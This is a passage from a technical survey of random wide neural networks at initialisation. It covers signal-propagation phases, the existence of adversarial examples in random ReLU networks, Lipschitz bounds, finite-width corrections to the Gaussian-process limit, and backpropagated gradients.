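For the erf network on the ordinary sphere, the threshold $d/(2\nu)$ is about 2.5, so the limit is already non-Gaussian. For images with 784 pixels, $d = 783$ and the threshold is around 1,000. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs of points on a sphere are almost perpendicular, so the many weakly correlated pairs far from the spike outweigh the few strongly correlated pairs inside it. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore expect Gaussian fluctuations to be unusual for high-dimensional data. The fluctuations still shrink with depth, and in the erf network their variance falls by about 28% per layer.

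### Collapse, with ReLU in between

The 2024 paper proves that in the ordered phase, where $\chi_1 < 1$, the output at every input converges to the same random constant as depth grows, and the slopes vanish exponentially. Nearly all the variance moves to frequency $\ell = 0$.

The paper also classifies common activation functions by their value of $\chi_1$ at variance 1 without biases. ReLU and leaky ReLU have $\chi_1 = 1$, and tanh is chaotic, with $\chi_1 = 1.18$. The table lists GELU as ordered and the cumulative normal distribution function as chaotic, but direct calculation gives 1.07 for GELU and 0.28 for the cumulative normal, so the two entries seem to be swapped.

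ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases lies between the phases, and it treats large and small differences differently. The approximation for critical ReLU from the previous section gives

$$1 - c_L \approx \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c_0}} + 0.15\,L\right)^{-2},$$

where $c_0$ is the correlation at the first layer. If the inputs start much closer together than about $9/L$ radians, the first term dominates and the difference between them passes through almost unchanged. If they start further apart, the second term dominates and gives the $1/L^2$ decay from the previous section. The 2026 paper adds that the effect of the starting angle on the correlation is then only of order $1/L^3$.

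The output of a deep ReLU network is therefore nearly constant, but its slope doesn't vanish. After 100 layers, all but 0.4% of the variance is at frequency zero. On a circle of inputs, $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]$ must still equal 1, so that 0.4% has a root-mean-square frequency of about 17. In the infinite-width limit, the slope has the same Gaussian distribution at every input, which fits small ripples all over the sphere better than Di Lillo and colleagues' description of a nearly constant function with some isolated spikes. After 100 layers, these ripples are about 0.06 standard deviations high and about 0.1 radians wide.

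Isolated jumps do occur in deep Gaussian processes, where the layers are narrow. *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues, 2014) studies the simplest case, a chain of random functions of one variable, each drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. By the chain rule, the slope of the chain is the product of the slopes of its layers. The logarithm of the slope's size is then a sum of independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the size is approximately log-normal. This distribution has a heavy tail, and its average can be much larger than its typical value.

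Suppose we choose the kernel so that the average size of the slope stays at 1 at every depth. After ten layers the median is only about 0.02, while roughly 12% of slopes are larger than 1. Plots by Duvenaud and colleagues show functions that are almost flat in most places, with rare large jumps. Once one layer has mapped two regions of inputs to the same value, no later layer can separate them. (Their formula for the mean of the logarithm is too large in magnitude by a factor of two, and its variance should grow as $L$ rather than $L^2$, but neither slip changes the conclusion.)

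With several variables per layer, the slope becomes a product of random matrices. Duvenaud and colleagues find that as layers are added, the function responds to fewer and fewer directions of change in the input, and to only one in the limit. To prevent this, they feed the original input into every layer. The collapse comes from narrow layers rather than from $\chi_1 < 1$. In a very wide layer, the random factors average out, so changes in every input direction have the same growth rate.

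The table compares the phases using two pairs of inputs. The first pair is the image and its slightly altered version, and the second is two inputs that are uncorrelated at the first layer. For each pair, the table gives the distance between the two representations after 20 further layers, as a fraction of their length. At the first layer, this distance is 0.010 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second, a ratio of 0.007.

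| Network | $\chi_1$ | Original and altered image | Uncorrelated inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\sigma_w^2 = 1.5$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$ | 0.75 | 0.0006 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| ReLU, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, no biases | 1 | 0.010 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| erf, $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, no biases | 1.53 | 0.58 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| sign, no biases | infinite | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

In the erf and sign networks, a trivial change to an image has an effect comparable to replacing the image. In the ordered network, the distance between the original and the altered image is very small, but this overstates the network's robustness because the distance between uncorrelated inputs has also shrunk. The ratio of the two distances has roughly doubled since the first layer.

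With more layers this ratio stays at about 0.016. More generally, the 2026 paper proves that when $\chi_1 < 1$, if we subtract the output's average over the sphere and rescale the remainder to variance 1, the random function converges to a fixed limit as depth grows. In exact arithmetic, a deep ordered network therefore still distinguishes its inputs, but the differences shrink as depth grows. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers to about one part in ten million, so after roughly 80 layers the difference between the representations of the original and altered images would be no larger than the rounding error.

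## Estimating the most damaging small input change

The kernel describes how the network's outputs at two inputs vary together when the inputs are chosen without looking at the weights. Someone who knows the weights can search for the small input change that moves the output most. An input changed this way to fool a classifier is called an adversarial example. An untrained network hasn't learned to classify anything, so the usual test treats the sign of its output as the predicted class and checks whether the sign flips.

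### The gradient heuristic

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of the output's slopes with respect to the $d$ input components. A small step $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$. For a given step length, this change is largest when the step points along the gradient, where it is the step length times the gradient's norm. A step in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and typically changes the output less by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

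Suppose the input has norm $\sqrt d$, so that its components have an average square of 1, and scale the output to variance 1. As in the previous section, the slope in a direction perpendicular to $x$ has standard deviation $\chi_1^{L/2}$ per radian. One radian corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt d$, so the slope per unit of distance has standard deviation $\chi_1^{L/2}/\sqrt d$. Adding up the squares of about $d$ such slopes gives

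$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \approx d\cdot\frac{\chi_1^L}{d} = \chi_1^L.$$

For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, $\chi_1 = 1$, so the gradient norm is about 1 at any depth. The output is also of order 1, so a step of order 1 can flip its sign.

With $d = 10{,}000$ the input has norm 100, so a step of length 1 is 1% of that. This step changes the output by about 0.01 in a random direction and by about 1 along the gradient. Since the output is a standard Gaussian variable, it lies between −1 and 1 in 68% of draws, and in those draws a step of length 1 along the gradient is enough to flip its sign. A step of length 2 is enough in 95% of draws. The absolute values of the output's slopes with respect to the pixels add up to about 80, so moving every pixel by only 0.0125 in the direction of its slope also changes the output by 1.

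These figures assume that the gradient stays nearly constant along the step. We can check this in the Gaussian process limit, where $f(x)$, $\nabla f(x)$ and the output at a new point $x'$ are jointly Gaussian. Let $F$ be the correlation map applied $L$ times, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $x'$. If $f(x)$ is positive and we move a distance $s$ against the gradient, the expected output is

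$$f(x) - s\,\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\frac{F'(c)}{F'(1)}.$$

The actual output differs from this value by at most the typical change from a random step of the same length, here about 0.01. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies the ratio $F'(c)/F'(1)$ by $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle at that layer. With $\theta = 0.01$ and 20 layers, the ratio is 0.94. The step of length 1 therefore flips the sign in 65% of draws instead of 68%.

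### Theorems for finite networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed non-zero input, following the gradient for a distance of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ times a logarithmic factor flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows. Their proof requires only that the gradient doesn't vanish near the input, so the function need not be nearly linear. A random matrix with far more columns than rows can produce outputs in every direction, even after we delete all but a fixed fraction of its columns. Inactive ReLU neurons delete columns in this way, so the gradient norm stays above a constant.

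The narrowing condition excludes most networks that people use. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) replaces it with a much weaker one, which holds for large networks if, for example, every width is a polynomial in every other. The paper also shows that a single gradient step is enough. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, but a small step switches few neurons and the total change in the gradient is small, so the network is close to linear around the input.

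Their theorem is asymptotic. The proof requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be wider than $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ the largest width and $C$ a constant. With $\ell = 1$, $C = 1$ and $d_{\max} = 10{,}000$, the required width exceeds $10^{231}$. The condition also excludes widths that grow exponentially with the input dimension $d$, so the theorem left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust.

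*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) shows that a small step along the gradient can flip the sign of a random network's output. The depth is fixed and the widths can grow with the input dimension $d$ at any rate, so the theorem also covers the Gaussian process limit. The activation function can be any continuous, non-constant function whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. For inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, the probability of a flip approaches 1 even if the step length grows arbitrarily slowly with $d$.

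Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, but this is difficult to show because the gradient depends on the same weights as the network's output. In the first layer, for example, the activation slopes at $x$ depend on the weight matrix $W$ only through $Wx$. Once we fix $Wx$, the part of $W$ that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$ is still random and independent of $Wx$, so we can redraw that part. Montanari and Wu repeat this argument through the layers and write the output after the step in terms of averages over many neurons, which they can control.

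### How far away is the nearest change of class?

These theorems show that a sign flip exists nearby, but they don't rule out closer ones. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, use the Gaussian process limit to derive a lower bound on the distance to the nearest flip. For the sign to flip within a small ball around $x$, the output must vary by more than $|f(x)|$ inside the ball. Standard inequalities for Gaussian processes limit the largest variation over all points in the ball, and $|f(x)|$ is rarely smaller than this limit.

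The lower bound is on the $\ell^1$ norm of the input change, the sum of the absolute values of its components. When the components of $x$ are of order 1, $x$ has $\ell^1$ norm of order $d$, and the nearest flip is at least of order $\sqrt d$ away, up to logarithmic factors. In the Euclidean norm, $x$ has norm of order $\sqrt d$, and the nearest flip is at least of order 1 away. In both norms, the ratio of this minimum distance to the norm of $x$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the lower bound agrees with the theorems above.

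| Result | Activation | Hidden widths | Distance to a flip, divided by $\lVert x\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | each much narrower than the last | at most $1/\sqrt d$ times a log factor |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | less than exponential in the narrowest | at most a constant times $1/\sqrt d$ |
| Montanari and Wu | nearly any | any growing widths | at most $1/\sqrt d$ times any growing factor |
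| De Palma and colleagues | ReLU | infinite | at least $1/\sqrt d$ divided by log factors |

In ReLU networks without biases, the variance of the weights doesn't affect the comparison, because rescaling the weights multiplies the output and its gradient by the same number.

The formula of De Palma and colleagues and the heuristic agree on the scaling but have very different constants. For $d = 10{,}000$ and a 10% chance of failure, the formula guarantees a Euclidean distance of only about 0.0006, while the heuristic gives 0.13. De Palma and colleagues note that their constant is not sharp. Their experiments are better evidence for the size of the effect. For each input dimension, they attacked 200 random residual networks (networks in which some layers add their input to their output) at ten random inputs each. From about 100 input dimensions upwards, the median distances scaled as predicted.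 Training similar networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 did not change the distances' order of magnitude.

De Palma and colleagues also prove that a perturbation whose direction is chosen in advance must be much larger, a constant fraction of the input's norm. None of their bounds depend on the weight or bias variances, and they say that the results extend easily to other activation functions. The independence from the variances relies on a property of ReLU, whose layers never increase the distance between inputs relative to the scale of the output. In a chaotic erf network, the guaranteed distance would have to shrink like $\chi_1^{-L/2}$.

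### The steepest slope anywhere

The gradient at $x$ measures sensitivity only at that input. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $|f(x)-f(y)|/\|x-y\|$ over all pairs of inputs, which for these networks is the largest gradient norm at any input. For every input $x$, the sign of $f$ can't flip within a distance of $|f(x)|$ divided by the Lipschitz constant.

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, showed that for one hidden ReLU layer the constant is of order $\sqrt d$. In wide networks, their first-layer weights are smaller than ours and their last-layer weights are larger. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ converts their results to our scaling. The constant is then of order 1, the same as the gradient norm at a single input. For $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, their bounds become

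$$\frac14 \le \mathrm{Lip}(f) \le C\,(3\sqrt2)^L\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}},$$

where the lower bound requires $N$ to be at least of order $dL^2$. At $L = 20$ the factor $(3\sqrt2)^L$ is about $3.6\times10^{12}$, so these bounds left open whether a deep network has enormously steep slopes somewhere.

For wide networks without biases, it does not. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor. In our scaling,

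$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \asymp \sqrt{\ln(eL)},$$

where $\asymp$ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two fixed constants. The right-hand side is 1 for one hidden layer, 2.0 for 20 and 2.8 for 1,000.

A rough count explains the logarithm. In a deep ReLU network, slopes at inputs more than about $1/L$ radians apart differ substantially, and the sphere has room for roughly $L^d$ inputs spaced that far apart. The slope in any one direction is Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The largest of $L^d$ independent draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln L^d}$ standard deviations, so the largest slope is about $\sqrt{2\ln L}$.

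The same count shows how the global constant differs from the local gradient when an attacker may change only one pixel. At a given input with $d = 10{,}000$, the steepest single-pixel slope is about 0.04. Dirksen and colleagues' lower bound implies that a single pixel can have a slope of order $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ if the attacker can also choose the input. When the attacker may change all pixels, choosing the input increases the slope only by the logarithmic factor.

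The matching bounds require $N$ to be at least of order $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For 784 inputs and 20 hidden layers, this is about $2\times10^{11}$ neurons per layer, times an unspecified constant. If the biases are drawn from a fixed Gaussian distribution, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound rises to order $\sqrt L + \sqrt{\ln N}$.

### Worst-case sensitivity without chaos

The gradient's advantage of $\sqrt d$ over a random direction comes from the number of input dimensions. The phase scales the effect of both directions by the same factor, $\chi_1^{L/2}$. The table shows the chance that a change of up to 1% of the input's norm flips the sign. It uses the Gaussian process limit with $d = 10{,}000$ and the networks from the previous section, with 20 layers after the first.

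| Network | $\chi_1$ | Random direction | Along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\sigma_w^2 = 1.5$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$ | 0.75 | 0.02% | 4% |
| ReLU, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, no biases | 1 | 0.3% | 65% |
| erf, $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, no biases | 1.53 | 19% | almost 100% |

A random input change of 1% barely changes the output of the critical ReLU network, but a well-chosen change of the same size usually flips the output's sign. A network can therefore be sensitive in the worst direction before any training, even outside the chaotic phase. In the ordered phase, this sensitivity shrinks with depth. The 4% in the first row falls to about 0.3% with 40 layers instead of 20.

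Very deep critical ReLU networks also resist small input changes, because their output is nearly constant. Bartlett and colleagues prove that with at least $d^3$ hidden layers of suitable width, the output has the same sign for every input with probability at least 0.9. The Gaussian process formula suggests that gradient steps start to fail at much smaller depths. The gradient changes direction once the input has moved through an angle of order $1/L$, so a single straight step can change the output by at most about $1.4\sqrt d/L$ standard deviations. For $d = 10{,}000$, this limit is 7 standard deviations at 20 layers and 0.14 at 1,000 layers. A change of 0.14 standard deviations would flip the sign in about 11% of draws of the weights.

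This protection does little for a classifier, since a network that gives every input the same sign can't separate two classes. Montanari and Wu point out that any function that is positive on a substantial share of the sphere and negative on another must have adversarial examples. If each sign covers half of a high-dimensional sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, at least 68% of inputs lie within a distance of about 1 of an input with the other sign, and a linear function attains this minimum. Networks with tanh or erf activations and no biases always split the sphere evenly, because $-x$ gives the output $-f(x)$.

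That argument applies to inputs spread evenly over the sphere, but real images are not distributed that way. Daniely and Schacham stress that people classify images without being fooled by small changes, so the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists. Their theorem holds for any fixed input, and therefore for most inputs from any distribution, including those on which another network would be robust.

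## Checking the predictions on networks of finite width

The predictions for ordered, critical and chaotic networks assume infinitely wide layers. A real network has perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand neurons per layer, and how far it departs from the predictions depends on its depth as well as its width.

### How to run the test

We can check the recursion by drawing 1,000 networks with the same architecture and initial variances, and passing the same two inputs through each. At every layer of each network, we compute the correlation $c = q_{12}/\sqrt{q_{11}q_{22}}$ from averages over the neurons. We then plot the mean, the median and the range of the middle 68% of draws against depth, next to the correlation from the recursion. For nearly identical inputs, it is better to plot the logarithm of $1-c$, and to compute $1-c$ from the difference between the layer's vectors for the two inputs,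 because subtracting $c$ from 1 loses precision when $c$ is close to 1.

The measured correlation has to be defined in the same way as the predicted one. Some papers compute it from the values after the activation function instead of the pre-activations, which shifts the curve by one layer in a network without biases.

With 1,000 draws, the sampling error of the mean is about 3% of the standard deviation between draws, so a smaller discrepancy could be due to chance. Finite-width effects shrink as the layers widen. Doubling the width should divide the standard deviation by about 1.4 and halve the shift in the mean. A discrepancy that stays the same as the width grows suggests a mistake, such as a wrong weight variance. The standard deviation also matters because, when it is large, few individual networks behave like the average.

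### Where the error comes from

Take a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, and follow one input. Given the values in one layer, the pre-activations in the next are exactly Gaussian, with a variance $V$ that depends on the draw. Each layer of width $N$ changes this variance to

$$V' = V\cdot\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N 2\,\phi(g_j)^2,$$

where the $g_j$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The factor multiplying $V$ has mean 1 and variance $5/N$. Infinite-width theory replaces it with 1, but at width 300 it typically differs from 1 by 13%.

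These errors accumulate because nothing pulls $V$ back. If $V$ starts at 1, then after $L$ hidden layers it still has mean 1, but its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \Big(1+\frac5N\Big)^L - 1 \approx \frac{5L}{N} \quad\text{for small } \frac LN.$$

The depth-to-width ratio $L/N$ therefore controls the error. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) shows that when depth and width are both large, $\ln V$ is Gaussian with mean $-5L/(2N)$ and variance $5L/N$. The median of $V$ falls as $e^{-5L/(2N)}$, while the mean stays at 1 only because a few draws are very large. If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/N_l$ over the layers replaces $L/N$, so one narrow layer can contribute most of the error.

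The variance drifts in the ReLU network, where the slope of the variance map at its fixed point, $F'(q^*)$, is 1. It does not drift in the erf network with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, where the slope is 0.25, so the accumulated fluctuations of $V$ have a variance only 7% larger than that of the fluctuations from a single layer.

Fluctuations in a small decorrelation accumulate in both networks. Each layer multiplies $1-c$ by a random factor, so $\ln(1-c)$ follows a random walk. While $1-c$ is small, the variance of its logarithm after $L$ layers of width $N$ is about $8L/N$ in the ReLU network and $7L/N$ in the erf network. After 20 layers of the erf network, the distance between two nearby representations typically differs from its predicted value by a factor of 1.2 at width 1,000 and 1.4 at width 300. The prediction thus gives the right order of magnitude for a single network but not a precise value.

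### The leading correction to the Gaussian distribution

Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, calculated the corrections of order $1/N$ layer by layer for general activation functions. The calculation tracks three quantities, with names from physics:

- The core kernel is the infinite-width covariance.
- The self-energy, divided by $N$, is the shift in the average covariance.
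- The four-point vertex, divided by $N$, describes how the entries of a layer's random covariance matrix vary together from draw to draw.

The four-point vertex makes the distribution non-Gaussian. A mixture of Gaussians with different variances has more values near zero and more extreme values than a single Gaussian. The vertex also measures how strongly neurons in the same layer depend on each other. This dependence disappears only at infinite width.

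Daniel Roberts, Yaida and Boris Hanin extended these recursions to the training of networks in a 2022 book, and Hanin later put the expansion at initialisation on a rigorous footing. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, turn the correction into an explicit probability density. For one neuron and one input in the ReLU network, it is

$$p(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1 + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3)\right], \qquad \kappa_4 = 3\left[\Big(1+\frac5N\Big)^L - 1\right].$$

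The fourth cumulant $\kappa_4$, the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance, is zero for a Gaussian variable. The polynomial is positive for $|z|$ below 0.74 or above 2.33 and negative in between, so the correction moves probability from intermediate values to the centre and the tails.

Nica and Ortmann compared this density with about 17 million simulated values per layer, at width 100 and depths 2, 4 and 8. The Gaussian approximation got worse with depth, and the corrected density was closer to the simulations than the Gaussian at each depth. They also tested the first-order recursion for the fourth cumulant at width 64 and depths up to 32, and it underestimated the cumulant in the deeper networks. For one input at depth 32, it gives $5L/N = 2.5$ for the variance of $V$, while the exact value is 10.1.

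When $\kappa_4$ exceeds 4, the corrected density becomes negative near $z = \pm1.7$, so it no longer describes a probability distribution. ReLU networks reach this threshold at a depth of about $0.17N$.

### How fast the error shrinks

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For networks of fixed depth, Nica and Ortmann prove that this distance is of order $1/N$ for the Gaussian approximation and $1/N^2$ for the corrected one. For one hidden ReLU layer and one input, the leading term gives an error of about $0.9/N$ for the Gaussian approximation, or 0.3 percentage points at width 300.

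In *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, Celli (2026) proves that adding terms to the Edgeworth expansion can reduce the error to order $N^{-m}$ for any whole number $m$. When the expansion starts from a Gaussian with the network's own average covariance, the error is also at least of that order.

Celli reports that an expansion including an eighth-degree polynomial fits a one-hidden-layer ReLU network poorly at small widths. But the printed coefficient of this polynomial seems to be wrong. It falls as $1/N$, whereas a direct calculation gives about $25/(128N^2)$. At width 20, the printed value is 58 times too large. The poor fit is therefore weak evidence against using higher-order terms.

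These theorems assume that the covariance matrix of the chosen inputs is invertible. The constant in Celli's general bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation $c$, that eigenvalue is $1-c$, which is 0.00005 for the image and its slightly altered version. The rate still holds for such a pair, but the constant may be very large.

A bound at a few inputs also doesn't cover the inputs between them. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) extends such a bound to whole functions. It uses the quadratic Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square difference possible when random networks are paired with draws from the Gaussian process.

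For $k$ inputs, their bound on the total error is of order $\sqrt{k/N}$, so at a fixed width it becomes useless as the number of inputs grows. Dividing the error by $\sqrt k$ gives an error per input that does not grow with $k$. This lets them fill the input region with ever finer grids and obtain a bound of order $1/\sqrt N$ on the largest difference anywhere in the region.

| Result | Networks | Inputs | Distance | Error |
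|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nica and Ortmann, Gaussian | any fixed depth | finitely many | total variation | $1/N$ |
| Nica and Ortmann, corrected | any fixed depth | finitely many | total variation | $1/N^2$ |
| Celli | any fixed depth | finitely many | total variation | $1/N^m$ |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | one hidden layer, polynomial activation | any closed and bounded set | Wasserstein, largest difference | $1/\sqrt N$ |

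All four results assume Gaussian weights in their main form, though Celli describes an extension to other weights in the hidden layers. The result for whole functions excludes ReLU, tanh and deep networks. Wiederhold and colleagues cite an earlier bound of order $N^{-1/8}$ that holds for any depth. It requires a smooth activation function and also controls derivatives. At width 300, $N^{-1/8}$ is still 0.49.

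### When depth and width grow together

A rate for fixed depth doesn't describe networks whose depth is comparable to their width, so Li and colleagues let depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio. With ordinary ReLU, this limit is trivial for two inputs because each layer raises their correlation by a finite amount. Any positive ratio $t = l/N$ corresponds to infinitely many layers in the limit, so the correlation is already 1 there.

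To slow this down, they make the activation function more linear as the width grows, a change known as shaping. They give it slope $1 + a_+/\sqrt N$ for positive numbers and $1 + a_-/\sqrt N$ for negative ones. The correlation then follows a stochastic differential equation, an equation for a quantity that changes through a steady drift plus continuous random noise:

$$dc = \big[\nu(c) + \mu(c)\big]\,dt + (1-c^2)\,dB,$$

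$$\nu(c) = \frac{(a_+-a_-)^2}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} - c\arccos c\Big), \qquad \mu(c) = -\tfrac12\,c\,(1-c^2).$$

Here $B$ is Brownian motion, whose change over a short interval $dt$ is Gaussian with variance $dt$. The term $\nu$ comes from the bend in the activation function and is the only one that remains in the infinite-width theory. The other drift term and the noise come from finite width and are present even in a linear network. According to this equation, correlations in a linear network eventually approach 1 or −1, whereas infinite-width theory predicts that they are preserved.

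The noise vanishes at $c = 1$, so a correlation that gets close to 1 tends to stay there. Li and colleagues use this to explain why correlations in ordinary ReLU networks also approach 1 faster than infinite-width theory predicts. For those networks, they replace the differential equation with a layer-by-layer recursion that includes noise.

Only the scaling $1/\sqrt N$ gives an interesting limit. If the slopes approach 1 more slowly, the correlation jumps to 1, and if they approach it faster, the limit is the same as for a linear network. For many inputs, the whole covariance matrix follows a similar equation in the limit. The outputs are Gaussian given the final matrix, but that matrix is random, so no single kernel describes the network.

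Li and colleagues tested both versions with 8,192 simulated networks of width and depth 150, using inputs with correlation 0.3. In the shaped network, with $a_+ = 0$ and $a_- = -1$, infinite-width theory gives a final correlation of 0.38. The simulated median was about 0.55, and about 20% of the networks ended above 0.9. The stochastic equation closely matched the whole distribution. In the appendix of *The Neural Covariance SDE*, they repeated the comparison at several widths and found that the largest gap between the simulated and predicted cumulative distributions shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

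For smooth activation functions, they use $s\,\phi(x/s)$ with $s$ proportional to $\sqrt N$, after shifting and scaling $\phi$ so that $\phi(0) = 0$ and $\phi'(0) = 1$. The variance for a single input can then explode at a finite depth-to-width ratio if and only if

$$\tfrac34\,\phi''(0)^2 + \phi'''(0) > 0.$$

Tanh is safe, since $\phi''(0) = 0$ and $\phi'''(0) = -2$. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is safe only if one shifts its input by at least $\ln(7/4) \approx 0.56$. (The paper prints a threshold of $\log(5/4) \approx 0.097$, but the derivatives it lists for softplus give $\ln(7/4)$.)

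### Finite width near the edge of chaos

In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) measured how width changes the behaviour of critical networks. They fed two orthogonal inputs to tanh networks with $\sigma_w^2 \approx 1.95$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.09$ and widths from 50 to 400. For each width, they subtracted each layer's mean pre-activation, then averaged the decorrelation $\varepsilon = 1-c$ over 10,000 networks.

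When they plotted $N\varepsilon$ against $l/N$, the curves for different widths fell onto one another. This behaviour is called finite-size scaling. They fit the common curve with

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dl} = -\frac{\mu}{N}\,\varepsilon - \kappa\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\kappa \approx 0.233$ follows from infinite-width theory and $\mu \approx 0.66$ comes from the fit. (This $\mu$ is a constant, unrelated to the drift term above.) In an infinitely wide network only the last term remains, and the decorrelation falls as $1/(\kappa l)$. At finite width, the other term takes over once $l$ exceeds about $N/\mu$, and the decay becomes exponential. The equation is a plausible description rather than a derivation, since Tamai and colleagues did not calculate $\mu$ from first principles.

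They conclude that infinite-width theory is reasonably accurate if $N \ge \mu L$. This standard is loose, since for a deep network with $N = \mu L$, their equation gives an average decorrelation about 42% below the infinite-width value. The rule also covers only the average, so individual networks may deviate more.

Finite width also affects the phases. Tamai and colleagues followed tiny perturbations through 100,000 layers and measured their average growth rate. In very narrow tanh networks, perturbations shrank at every weight variance they tried, so there was no chaotic phase. As the width increased, the growth rate rose and became positive above some weight variance. At width 50, the rate was close to the infinite-width prediction.

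### Width 300 at depths 10 and 240

The table compares ReLU networks with 10 and 240 hidden layers. Both have 300 neurons per layer, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, with the input scaled so that the first-layer variance is 1. Ranges cover the middle 68% of draws. The last two rows are for an input change so small that an infinitely wide network would pass it on almost unaltered.

| Quantity | Infinite width | Depth 10 | Depth 240 |
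|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-to-width ratio | 0 | 0.033 | 0.8 |
| Mean of the variance $V$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median of $V$ | 1 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Range of $V$ | 1 | 0.61 to 1.38 | 0.02 to 1.0 |
| Fourth cumulant $\kappa_4$, exact | 0 | 0.54 | 155 |
| Fourth cumulant, first order ($15L/N$) | 0 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Small decorrelation relative to its starting value, median | 1 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Same, range | 1 | 0.56 to 1.6 | 0.02 to 2.5 |

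At depth 10, the Gaussian prediction should work well for most purposes. Its error in the probability of any event at a single input is at most about 3 percentage points, though the relative error is larger in the tails. The probability that an output lies more than three standard deviations from zero is 0.27% under the Gaussian, but about 0.6% when computed from either the corrected density or the log-normal distribution of $V$. The predicted distance between the representations of two similar inputs should typically be right to within about 30%.

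At depth 240, the average squared output is still exactly 1, but a typical network has a much smaller output. The output lies within 0.1 of zero in about 30% of draws, compared with 8% for a Gaussian. The first-order correction gives a negative density over part of its range, so the log-normal distribution of $V$ is appropriate here instead.

At depth 240, different inputs still converge as predicted, but not at the predicted rate. For two inputs that are uncorrelated at the first layer, infinite-width theory gives a final decorrelation of 0.0007. Adding the finite-width drift and noise lowers the median to roughly 0.0003, with a several-fold spread in either direction.

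The critical tanh network is less sensitive to width, at least on average. According to Tamai and colleagues' equation with $\mu = 0.66$, its average decorrelation is about 2% below the infinite-width value at depth 10 and 25% below it at depth 240. To match the accuracy of the 10-layer ReLU network, the 240-layer one would need the same depth-to-width ratio, or 7,200 neurons per layer.

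## Choosing initial weights so that a deep network can be trained

During training, inputs pass forward through the layers, and error signals pass backward from the output as gradients. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a random network can be trained only if differences between inputs survive to the output and differences between their gradients survive on the way back. If this is right, the correlation depth scale $\xi_c$ limits how deep a trainable network can be for given initial variances.

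### Gradients on the way back

Let $E$ be the loss that training reduces, and write $\delta_i^l = \partial E/\partial z_i^l$ for its slope with respect to one pre-activation. By the chain rule,

$$\delta_j^l = \phi'(z_j^l)\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{ij}^{l+1}\,\delta_i^{l+1}.$$

The gradient for the weight $W_{ij}^l$ is $\delta_i^l$ times the neuron value that this weight multiplies, so the weight gradients grow or shrink along with $\delta$. Now square both sides and average over the weights. If the weights are independent of the $\delta_i^{l+1}$, all the cross terms average to zero, and for layers of equal width

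$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta_j^l)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2\big]\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta_i^{l+1})^2\big] = \chi_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta_i^{l+1})^2\big].$$

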